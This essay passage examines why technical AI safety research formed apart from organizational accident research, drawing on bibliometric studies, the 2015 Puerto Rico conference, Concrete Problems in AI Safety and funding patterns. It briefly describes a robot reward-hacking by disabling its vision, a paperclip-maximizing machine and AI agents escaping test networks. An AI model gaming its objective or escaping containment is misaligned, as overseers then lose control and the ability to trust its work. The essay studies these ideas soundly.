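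Pacific Gas and Electric shows how mistaking reliability for safety can affect which cases researchers choose. An electricity company earns a reputation for reliability by keeping the power on. In recent years, Pacific Gas and Electric has deliberately cut power in dry, windy weather to keep its lines from starting wildfires. The shutoffs make the supply less reliable but the public safer.

Perrow, for his part, put too much weight on redundancy, a technique for improving reliability. He argued that the usual safety measures add complexity and so make matters worse. Leveson and her colleagues agree with him about backups, which they rank among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. But engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, for instance by replacing a flammable material with one that doesn't burn, and that may make the system simpler. Whether accidents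 are inevitable would then depend on a system's design rather than its industry.

They add that simple, loosely coupled designs are often inefficient. Perrow could reply that an organization under pressure to produce may keep choosing the efficient design even when its engineers know of a safer one.

### Resilience engineering and its meetings

The first resilience engineering symposium took place in Söderköping, Sweden, on 25–29 October 2004 (Hollnagel, Rigaud and Besnard, 2011, *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium*). The Swedish civil aviation authority and nuclear power inspectorate paid for the small gathering of senior researchers, according to a 2006 review of the resulting book, *Resilience Engineering*. Two of the book's editors, Hollnagel and Woods, came from human-machine interaction and ergonomics. The third, Leveson, came from system safety, so resilience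 engineering and system safety were never fully separate.

The founders did want some distance from older methods. Hollnagel and Rigaud (2006), in *Proceedings of the second resilience engineering symposium*, complained that hindsight dominated conventional system safety and that its effort went into tabulating errors and calculating probabilities. Symposia followed in the south of France, at Juan-les-Pins in 2006 and 2008 and at Sophia Antipolis in June 2011, where the new Resilience Engineering Association held its first general assembly. The eighth symposium was in Kalmar, Sweden, in 2019.

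Critics asked what was new about resilience engineering. Bergström, van Winsen and Henriqson (2015) note in *On the rationale of resilience in the domain of safety* that two contributors to the field's first book had already wondered whether research on "high reliability organisations" covered the same subject. Few resilience engineers answered. Haavik calls this a silent debate, in which one side has produced a large literature with little or no reference to the other.

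In a comparison first published online in 2016, Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues had trouble finding a disagreement between high reliability researchers and resilience engineers. When one side proposed a difference, the other tended to say it meant the same thing. Haavik and colleagues settled on a difference of emphasis. High reliability researchers describe safety as a "dynamic non-event", an absence of accidents that people maintain through constant adjustment, while resilience engineers treat the adjustments as events worth studying in their own right. The paper recommends that the two groups cooperate but remain separate.

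So two groups can study similar workplaces and hardly disagree, yet seldom cite each other. Few citations between accident research and AI safety would not, by themselves, show that either group had considered and rejected the other's ideas.

### Departments, industries and computers

Normal accident theory was discussed mostly in sociology and management. Perrow's CV lists sessions on his work at the Academy of Management in 1995 and in a section of the American Sociological Association in 1999, and a journal symposium in March 2004 that included Sagan and the high reliability theorist Karl Weick. La Porte was a political scientist at Berkeley, and Roberts worked in the business school there. Resilience engineers tended to come from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Bergström and colleagues identified seven main journals for resilience engineering, four of them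 devoted to ergonomics or human factors. Leveson had been a professor of computer science before she moved to aeronautics at MIT.

Accident researchers studied computers from early on, usually as equipment used in industries other than computing. One of the Berkeley group's six research topics was whether new technology, especially information technology, always makes hazardous work safer. Leveson co-wrote the best-known study of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors contributed to massive overdoses in the 1980s. The programme of the 2011 resilience symposium covered remote monitoring of patients and automatic collection of safety data in air traffic control. It also included a learning system that combined neural networks with fuzzy logic to help operators diagnose accidents in nuclear plants, which were the hazard being studied.

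None of the four traditions had a software company among its founding cases. Their researchers encountered software in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where a regulator or an operating company could give them access.

### What counts of the literature show

*Safety Science*, the main general journal, began in 1976 as the *Journal of Occupational Accidents* and took its present name in 1991. *Collaboration networks evolution of Safety Science from 1976 to 2019* (Goerlandt, Li and Reniers, 2022) examined all 4,004 of its articles and reviews from those years. The early volumes dealt largely with topics such as slippery floors, ladders and cranes, and organizational ones became prominent later.

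The largest group of authors connected by co-authorship had 14 of the 344 authors (4%) in the first period, up to 1990, and 1,449 of 6,595 (22%) between 2008 and 2019. The field has acquired a core, but most authors are still outside it, and 79% of authors in the last period published only one paper in the field. The network's density, the share of all possible pairs of authors who have written together, fell from 0.005 to 0.001, and Goerlandt and colleagues infer that the community became less integrated. That inference is doubtful because density nearly always falls when a network grows, and the average author's number of co-authors rose from 1.6 to 3.9 over the same years.

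Studies of individual industries can show which theory researchers choose. *Safety and reliability in aviation* (Muecklich, Sikora and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 aviation studies that applied or discussed normal accident theory, high reliability theory or resilience engineering.

| Theory in the study | 1984–2005 | 2006–2010 | 2011–2015 | 2016–April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents only | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
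| High reliability only | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Resilience engineering only | 0 | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| Normal accidents and high reliability | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| High reliability and resilience | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Normal accidents and resilience | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Sixty of the studies used one theory and 17 used two. (Muecklich and colleagues give 61 and 16 in their text, but their table adds up to 60 and 17.) No study after 2010 relied on Perrow's theory alone. The review doesn't measure how much aviation research uses none of these theories, and it left out system safety. It also doesn't count citations, and a paper built on resilience engineering may well cite Perrow in its introduction.

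Resilience engineers evidently do cite Perrow. *Who?* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2019) analysed 454 documents that use the phrase "resilience engineering" and found him cited so widely that a citation to him is little guide to a paper's topic. Co-authorship was patchier. Hollnagel and Woods linked researchers in Europe, the United States and Brazil, but some of the most productive and most cited authors had no connection to the association's community. The field also had no journal of its own.

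An earlier review by Patriarca and others, which shares the title *Resilience Engineering* with the first book, analyzed 472 works by co-citation, which treats two works as close when later authors often cite them together. The reviewers found five themes within this one tradition: the need for resilience, modelling, definitions, reflection on the field, and improvisation.

Closely related terms can also divide readers. Li, Goerlandt and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research*, found 1,135 papers with "safety culture" or "safety climate" in the title, but only six with both. Titles are short, so the small overlap proves little by itself, but the two sets of papers also drew on partly different sources.

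### Which book should an outsider cite?

No single reference for the claim that organizations cause accidents is neutral. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, an introductory report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, presents six perspectives. Perrow is the most famous name, but he is an odd authority on running an AI laboratory because he recommended abandoning the most dangerous systems. The high reliability literature is more encouraging, but a critic can reply that its researchers chose organizations that were already doing well.

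Specialists often cite this dispute as a formality. Bourrier observes that nearly every article on hazardous organizations includes a few respectful paragraphs on the high reliability model, and Haavik reports the complaint that people cite Perrow only to show that they know the literature. AI safety researchers don't have this habit, so their papers might contain fewer of these citations even if they had read as much as the specialists.

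But the rivalry cannot fully explain the separation, because it didn't stop medical researchers from using accident research. After the US Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err is Human* drew attention to preventable deaths in hospitals, they took up high reliability ideas while the dispute was still unresolved. They also used one branch more than the others. According to a US health agency's note on Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, medical authors cite the book less often than high reliability theory. Counting only citations to Perrow would therefore underestimate medicine's contact with accident research. A count for AI safety could also be too low unless it covered all four traditions, including the books and symposium papers in which resilience engineers publish much of their work.

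## How technical AI safety formed outside accident research

Perrow published *Normal Accidents* about 16 years before anyone founded an institute devoted to AI safety, so earlier work on accidents was available to the founders. Their backgrounds and the audience they hoped to persuade better explain why the field formed separately from accident research.

### Philosophers and mathematicians

The fear that machines might escape human control is older than the study of organizational accidents. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces this fear to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and living things. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the field, published an essay on the danger in 1960, 18 years before Turner's book on disasters. He warned that learning machines could overcome some of their designers' limitations and come to dominate people.

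The organized field grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in about 2000, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It uses up everything within reach, including people, though it bears them no ill will. Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2013 MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics, mainly the theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide.

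Leveson might have recognized part of the paperclip story. The machine is perfectly reliable, because no part of it is broken and it does exactly what its specification requires, yet it still causes a catastrophe. But the story has no company, operators or regulator in it, so it does not explain who connected the machine to the steel supply or what happened to the first complaint. Leaving them out is reasonable if the machine will be far cleverer than any organization that tries to stop it, which was the case that worried these writers most.

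### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The closest thing to a founding meeting was a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015. The attendee list, Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), has biographies of 77 people, and none mentions research on accidents, safety engineering or hazardous work. The attendees with the closest backgrounds were a lawyer who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission; the director of a Cambridge centre on existential risk, who had helped set up a research project on systemic risk; and an AI researcher who had led work on risk management systems at the investment firm BlackRock during the financial crisis. Elon Musk, whose rocket company presumably employed many safety engineers, also attended, but not as a safety engineer.

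The organizers did want outsiders. Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, describes the meeting as bringing AI builders together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and the list includes several of each, along with physicists and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The organizers apparently didn't think of accident research. An accident researcher couldn't easily have asked for an invitation either, because the organizers kept the conference private until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a forum post from the time.

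Geography did not keep the two fields apart. At least six of the attendees worked or studied at MIT, where Leveson taught, and three came from the University of California, Berkeley, where the high reliability project had begun. MIRI's office was also in Berkeley.

An attendance list also doesn't show what people had read or would read later. One of the 77, the machine learning pioneer Thomas Dietterich, later wrote about high reliability organizations for an AI audience. Still, the group didn't broaden much at first. A follow-up conference took place at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) notes that all three of the Cambridge centre's founders spoke there. Two of them had been in Puerto Rico.

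### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published the paper that gave the field its technical agenda. Olah (2016) announced it in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, complaining that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper still had ties to that discussion. Two of the six researchers had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and one was supported by a Future of Life Institute grant. Seven of the 29 people they thank for comments and conversations had also attended the conference. The 29 are mostly machine learning researchers, with a few philosophers and grantmakers, and none is known for studying accidents.

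*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) nevertheless calls its subject accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. According to the paper, accidents can happen when people specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other mistakes in implementing machine learning. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

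| Problem | What the robot does | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean | The objective omits something that matters |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its vision so that it finds no mess | The robot can satisfy the objective by cheating |
| Scalable oversight | Mishandles a stray phone because it can't ask about every object | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often |
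| Safe exploration | Tries out a mopping strategy and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | The robot learns by trial and error |
| Distributional shift | Uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | The training data came from a different setting |

Some of these problems are older worries restated in a form that engineers could test. Roytburg and Miller connect side effects to Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising an AI more capable than its supervisors.

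The paper's treatment of side effects illustrates its approach. Nobody can list every object that a robot shouldn't break, so Amodei and colleagues look for a general penalty. The simplest penalizes the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. But people change rooms too, and a robot with this penalty would try to stop them. A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is holding a heavy box.

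Amodei and colleagues also suggest keeping the robot out of positions from which it could easily do harm. For example, it shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. Such a position is almost exactly what Leveson calls a hazard, a state that leads to an accident when conditions turn unfavourable. They try to measure the robot's potential to do harm with "empowerment", the amount of control, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions gives it over its future situation. They explain that this fails as it stands, because a robot that can choose whether to press a button gets only one bit of empowerment from it, even if the button cuts the power to a million homes.

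They had reached one of system safety's central ideas without citing the field, then looked for a mathematical solution where a safety engineer might have looked for a physical safeguard, such as a lock on the door. They were willing to draw on other disciplines. For distributional shift, they borrowed from econometrics, which had developed ways to estimate some features of a process without modelling all of it. Unlike a study of an aircraft carrier's crew, econometrics supplied mathematics that they could put into a learning system.

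The paper's section on related efforts names two other communities, the engineers who verify systems such as aircraft collision avoidance and the "futurist community" around Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It also lists work on privacy, fairness, security and policy. It leaves out accident research, which is also absent from the reference list, even though Amodei and colleagues remark that accidents of this kind arise in almost any engineering discipline.

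### What an accident researcher would add

The definition assumes a human designer who had a certain task in mind. In a company, the designer may be a hundred people who want different things, and the wrong objective may be what one department asked for. If a firm sold a robot that was rewarded for not seeing any mess, an accident researcher would start with the faulty reward and ask why the design passed review, whether a tester had noticed the problem, and whether anyone with the power to delay the sale had heard about it.

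Amodei and colleagues consider a robot that was trained in a factory and uses harsh cleaning materials in an office. They want the robot to detect that it is somewhere unfamiliar and to act cautiously or ask for help. An accident researcher would also want to know who sold the robot to an office, and whether the engineers who knew its limits ever spoke to the buyer.

In its discussion of scalable oversight, the paper treats human judgment as accurate but scarce, and therefore something to ration. A resilience engineer would instead watch the person who answers the robot's questions. After a month of questions about candy wrappers, that person may be approving everything without looking, and the check will have stopped working even though the robot hasn't changed. To deal with the wet mop, a system safety engineer would fit a cover or a circuit breaker to the outlet, which protects people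 from every robot in the building, regardless of how its makers trained it.

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety culture affects which safety measures people can see and regard as legitimate, but doesn't carry those measures out. They warn against treating culture as a component that somebody can install, so these additions don't amount to a sixth problem called "safety culture".

In fairness, Amodei and colleagues were looking for problems that were ready for experiments, and their robot was fictional, so there was no real organization to study. But the narrow meaning of "accident" spread beyond the paper. OpenAI's *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, an announcement of the same work, equates preventing accidents with ensuring that AI systems do what people actually want. On that reading, if a robot mops a hospital corridor exactly as ordered and a nurse slips on the wet floor, the accident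 is outside the scope of AI safety.

Eight years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still introduced the subject with the cleaning robot. According to the paper, parts of software safety engineering apply to AI but are not enough to rely on alone. It also mentions a 2022 survey that widened "safety" to include monitoring and systemic effects. The field's boundary remains unsettled. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining AI safety as any research aimed at reducing harm from AI fits poorly with how the field's own researchers and organizations talk. That definition would include a study of shift handovers at an AI company.

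### From philosophy to large models

In early 2021, technical AI safety still had no independent conference. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), its researchers met at workshops and panels attached to the big AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. An accident researcher who wanted to meet them would have had to go to a machine learning event.

From about 2020, more researchers expected advanced AI to come from large neural networks, and they began to study existing ones. In March 2020, Olah and others published "Circuits", an attempt to work out what small groups of neurons in a network do. The company Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, both built around work on large neural networks, started in 2021.

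A July 2026 genealogy of the field covers 323 documented events, such as foundings, papers and grants. Foundations and strategy, meaning philosophy, forecasting and the mathematics of ideal agents, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. These figures count only the events collected, not all activity in the field, and the search covered recent years in far more detail than early ones.

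The percentages also rest on small numbers. Philosophy accounted for six of the nine events in the first period (67%) and about five of the 82 non-grant events in the last (6%), so its share fell because technical work grew. The genealogy doesn't list the study of accidents or organizations as a research direction. However, its author chose the categories and might have filed a study of a laboratory's management under governance.

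Large models drew safety researchers into industry. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work there to study the most advanced systems. The companies they joined had deadlines, customers and shift work, which accident researchers could have observed. By 2023 there were real owners of AI systems to study, whereas the cleaning robot's owner in 2016 was hypothetical.

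### Government institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023. Governments already employed nuclear inspectors and air accident investigators who knew how organizations fail, but *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the early institutes as centred on technical professionals. It singles out the recruitment of Paul Christiano in the United States, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving in Britain, known for proposing to make AI systems safer by having them debate each other. Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with five others, and Irving is among the 29 people it thanks.

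Two famous names don't show who else worked at the institutes, which may well have hired safety engineers too. The choice was also practical, because the institutes wanted to work at the technical frontier and few people outside the existing field could do that. But it meant that when governments entered the field, they drew on the group of people who had formed it.

### The epistemic culture of AI safety

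Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied that circle from outside in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They call the circle an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They trace its founding ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to two related concerns, the welfare of people in the far future and the risk of human extinction.

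They examined four channels through which the community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They illustrated a typical path with an invented computing student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Nothing on this path would lead the student to Perrow's research on accidents.

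Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community has translated moral claims about humanity's future into technical solutions and policy recommendations. *Concrete Problems* fits this account, since it began with worries about catastrophe and ended up addressing reward functions. The argument may also explain why organizational research would have been hard to place, since that research usually explains how people came to do something. The community's preference for technical work isn't absolute, though, because it also produces policy recommendations.

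The training of people in technical AI safety also suggests that the field formed outside accident research. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said that they had mostly studied computing, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some philosophy and physics. Newcomers read *Superintelligence* and works by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

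Ahmed and her colleagues, however, began their study in 2022 by looking at the Future Fund, the philanthropy of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who was a prominent effective altruist. A search that starts there will find effective altruists and may miss an academic who works on robustness and has never heard of the movement. The researchers also openly criticize the community. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, records Ahmed urging policymakers to spend less time on speculative risks. The study deliberately excludes parallel communities, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed to accident research than, say, computer security is.

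The field was partly open to outsiders. Ahmed told Hendrix that some came for the money. Her example was again of computer scientists, professors who took a grant to be free of teaching for a semester and didn't look into the donor's beliefs.

### The case for a separate community

Many people in AI safety would say they had no choice but to work outside universities. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", as Krueger put it to Transformer. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Conn (2016) watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and reports, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, that researchers often insisted the talks should cover only short-term issues. If universities won't hire people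 to work on a problem, those people have to build their own institutes or give up the work.

Academics' dismissal of AI catastrophe as a fringe concern is a good explanation of why AI safety formed outside computer science departments. It explains much less about the separation from accident research, because the academics who dismissed the concern were mostly in AI. There is no sign that anyone approached Perrow or Leveson and was turned away. Perrow had spent decades arguing that some technologies are too dangerous to run, so he would probably not have called catastrophe a fringe concern.

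The dismissal may have mattered indirectly. The founders needed the respect of machine learning researchers, and the way to earn it was to offer problems those researchers could work on with their own methods. That was the stated purpose of *Concrete Problems*, and it succeeded. The paper would probably have persuaded fewer of them if it had discussed Three Mile Island at length.

Accident researchers seem to have made little effort to join AI safety research. They usually study places where accidents have happened or where people operate something dangerous every day, and in 2016 AI safety had only thought experiments and a hypothetical robot for them to study.

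## How publishing, funding and training keep the fields apart

The original reasons for the separation have weakened. AI companies are now large organizations that accident researchers could study, and safety has become a popular subject in the computer science departments that once dismissed it. But researchers learn what to cite mostly from existing papers, so they tend to omit work that earlier papers omitted.

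### How a reference gets into a paper

Suppose a doctoral student in machine learning is writing about AI agents that break out of test networks. She notices that one team ran several tests with a faulty network setting before anything went wrong, and that the team worried less about the setting after each harmless run. Diane Vaughan described the same pattern at NASA and called it normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to accept a departure from its own safety rules because nothing bad has yet followed.

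To cite Vaughan, the student has to know that organizational safety research exists. Her degree probably didn't cover it, and her supervisor may not encourage her to look. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) examined a related question, surveying 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewing 17, about research on human subjects. Some interviewees had advisers who opposed such research, and one doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that mattered while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

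She could also find Vaughan through a search engine, but searching for "sandbox escape" will mostly bring up other AI papers. She would have to search for something like "organizational accident", and people who know that phrase usually know the literature already.

Researchers also find work to cite through colleagues. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, took 1,746 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2025 and located their authors in a co-authorship network of 2.1 million researchers. These authors often cited people close to them in the network, especially to support their own arguments. An accident researcher who has never written with anyone in AI is far from all of them in such a network.

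AI writing assistants might change how often the two fields cite each other. Liu and colleagues also hid the sentences containing citations and asked six language models to write replacements. The models chose more distant authors and more famous, older works than the humans had, though *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models favoured recent work. A preference for famous works would help Perrow's *Normal Accidents* more than a paper from a resilience symposium. But the models were filling gaps in text that people had already written, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant would suggest a paragraph on organizations to someone who hadn't thought of one. Newer models might also choose differently.

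Reviewers can ask for the missing reference only if they know it, and machine learning conferences recruit most of their reviewers from machine learning. The big conferences also usually limit the main text to eight or ten pages, excluding references. Naming Vaughan therefore takes almost no space, but explaining her idea to readers who don't know it takes space that could hold a result. An author who is short of space will cut the explanation to a clause, or remove both it and the reference.

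The effects of these stages multiply. Suppose one author in five knows the accident literature, half of those think it relevant, and four in five of that half keep it in the final version. Then 8% of papers cite it, and new students mostly read papers that don't. Abolishing page limits would raise the share of papers citing it only to 10%, whereas doubling the number of authors who know the literature would raise it to 16%. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured these stages for accident research, but they illustrate why training may matter more than conference rules.

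### Speed, length and evidence

| | Technical AI safety | Accident research |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for a forum post or preprint, months for a conference | Often years for a field study or book |
| Venue | Preprints, forums, machine learning conferences | Books, journals, symposium proceedings |
| Length | About ten pages plus appendices | Long articles and whole books |
| Evidence | Automated metrics, model internals, attacks on models | Interviews, observation, documents |
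| Reward | Grants, jobs at AI companies, attention online | Academic posts, influence on regulators and operators |

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. By that estimate, a three-year field study of frontier AI would be like a 36-year study in another field. Some organizational safety research takes even longer. Vaughan's book on the Challenger launch came out in 1996, ten years after the accident.

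Machine learning safety research also tends to go out of date sooner than organizational safety research. A finding about one model's weaknesses may become obsolete when the company replaces the model, but Vaughan's account of how engineers came to accept a damaged seal is still useful. Reading only recent papers is therefore fairly sensible within machine learning, but it is a bad way to learn about accidents.

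Price is a smaller obstacle. Forum posts and preprints are free, while many accident journals charge readers who don't have access through a university library. But authors often post free copies, so a paywall is unlikely to stop someone who already knows which article they want.

The fields also expect different kinds of evidence. Aviation and nuclear engineers treat independent checks as normal. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reviewed ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks. With a sample this small, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers.

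Cost may discourage research on people more than disdain does. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees put the price of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people that would have cost $300,000. Survey respondents in every discipline valued human research more than their current practice reflected. They were also keener to do field studies, the kind of work accident researchers do best, than laboratory studies.

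Respondents rated how much different factors had held them back, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and effects on their careers and publications only about 1. These ratings are evidence against the idea that academic rewards are the main barrier. However, many respondents came from a multidisciplinary conference, and researchers who worried about straying from their field may have skipped it.

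### How far back researchers cite

Many of the classics of accident research are decades old, so a preference for new work could put the field at a disadvantage. In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) used a database of about 240 million papers to measure citation age, which is the year of the citing paper minus the year of the cited one. They sampled about 1% of the papers in each of 20 fields from 1980 to 2023, and sampled machine learning and natural language processing separately. A 2020 paper that cites only a 2016 work and *Normal Accidents*, from 1984, has citation ages of 4 and 36, which average 20.

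A preference for recent work evidently doesn't prevent a field from using accident research. Machine learning papers cited works that were 9.63 years old on average, compared with 11.20 in sociology and 14.90 in history. But the average was slightly lower in engineering (9.53), which includes system safety, and in medicine (9.47), which took up high reliability research.

The preference for recent work has grown. Since 2015, the share of citations to works more than ten years old has fallen by 12.8% in natural language processing and 5.5% in machine learning. Elsewhere in the paper, Wahle and colleagues describe these figures as falls in average citation age. An obvious explanation is that most of the work available to cite in a fast-growing field is new.

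Wahle and colleagues reject that explanation because average citation age still declines after they divide it by the logarithm of the number of papers published. This adjustment can't settle the matter because it can produce a decline by itself. If a field grew from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 and its average citation age stayed at ten years, the adjusted figure would fall by a quarter.

A low average citation age may also be an effect of rarely citing other fields. Researchers in natural language processing mostly cite computer science that is four to ten years old, but the works they cite from other fields are more often 10 to 20 years old and sometimes 40. Old books from outside the field are therefore not at a special disadvantage. If researchers stopped citing other fields for some unrelated reason, the average age of their citations would fall.

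### Company money

Much AI safety research is done inside companies, which might narrow what their researchers read. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Based on their funding acknowledgements, 4,801 papers had company funding, 25,190 had public or nonprofit funding and 19,820 had none.

From 2018 to 2022, the average age of cited work was 4.79 years in company-funded papers, 4.92 in papers with other funding and 5.08 in unfunded papers. (The text gives the last figure as 5.03.) The gap between company-funded and unfunded papers is about three and a half months. All three averages are roughly half the figure for machine learning in *Citation Amnesia*, which covered a much longer period and a far wider set of papers.

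Gnewuch and Ruas measured insularity by taking the share of company-funded papers' citations that went to other company-funded papers and subtracting the average share across the three groups. Company-funded papers scored 2 percentage points. The other groups scored higher on the same measure, so this result doesn't support the claim in the paper's full title that company-funded work is more insular. Papers in all three groups cited a narrow range of subjects. The ten most-cited subjects, eight of them within computer science, received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers and 72% in unfunded ones.

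Acknowledgements can understate company influence, because a paper by a company's own staff may thank no funder and so count as unfunded. The sample also leaves out reports that companies publish only on their own websites. Neither this study nor *Citation Amnesia* separates AI safety from other AI research, and neither counts citations to accident research.

Companies can also limit what outsiders learn about them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything that might reflect badly on the company, and that anticipating this review affected which projects people took on. Such staff would likely object to a study of how the company's managers had handled a warning.

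### Funding, fellowships and forums

Machine learning safety research has few sources of money outside AI companies, according to Celia Ford's December 2025 report for Transformer. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organizations depend on donors, very often donors with ties to effective altruism. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". The report discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

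A few such donors also fund much of the training. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Fellows presumably learn from their mentors what a good project looks like, and few of the mentors are likely to have studied a control room.

Ford doesn't mention any funder turning down a study of organizations. The concentration of funding and training could even help, since one funder or fellowship that took accident research seriously could introduce it to a large share of newcomers within a year or two, a degree of influence that nobody has over sociology.

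Many of these researchers publish on two web forums, LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum. In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) gave a stylized account of asking people outside universities and the big AI companies why they didn't write for machine learning venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. People who already work with everyone they want to talk to also have no reason to look for safety engineers.

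Krueger wondered whether staying out of journals also protected people from competition, because outsiders had to come to them to learn about the work. Commenters objected that anyone can read a forum post, whereas journals often charge for access. Another commenter warned that people can feel they are making progress on work that a reviewer would quickly recognize as a duplicate.

Ford records several advantages of insularity. Researchers who know each other can start work without a long vetting process, forum readers give quick, detailed comments, and the work is often free to read. These advantages matter a great deal to people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years. Conference review is also a poor alternative, since overworked reviewers increasingly delegate their reviews to ChatGPT. For accident research, the choice of venue may make little difference, because the average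 reviewer at a machine learning conference is no more likely to know Vaughan's work than the average reader of LessWrong.

### Three ideas from the sociology of science

In her 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures*, the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physics with molecular biology and argued that each had its own ways of producing and testing knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues borrowed the term "epistemic culture" for their study of AI safety. If the two safety fields are separate epistemic cultures, we would expect AI researchers to discount accident research even after reading it, and better search engines or free journals to change little.

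Bo and colleagues found a modest difference of this kind. In the baseline case of their statistical model, researchers who study AI's social side rated human research 0.74 points more useful than computational methods. The advantage was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, but still positive. One technical interviewee thought qualitative evidence might be "easier to manipulate", the sort of distrust the theory predicts. Technical researchers were also much less sure how to use these methods, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliarity. The survey didn't cover studies of AI companies themselves.

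In 1983, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the idea of boundary work, meaning the arguments scientists use to distinguish their own work from other people's, often to protect their authority or funding. The idea predicts that AI safety researchers will say accident research isn't AI safety, particularly when money is at stake.

There is some evidence of boundary work, in which researchers define what counts as part of their field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety researchers often treat research on certain harms from AI as marginal or as something other than AI safety. The Alignment Forum's moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough for membership, and that newcomers can earn trust by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. That might be difficult for someone from another safety field, such as a retired nuclear inspector, although the rule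 may simply be quality control. But no prominent AI safety researcher seems to have argued that accident research doesn't belong, and Bo and colleagues describe the field as having expanded to include system safety. Boundary work fits the dispute with AI ethics better than the separation from organizational safety research, which few people have argued about.

The historian Peter Galison studied what he called trading zones, places where physicists and engineers who disagreed about basic matters still worked together, using a simplified common language for the job at hand. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) says that in such a zone, each community uses the shared vocabulary in a way native to its own setting. Galison's idea implies that two fields will make contact when they need each other for a task, and that putting them in the same building won't achieve much.

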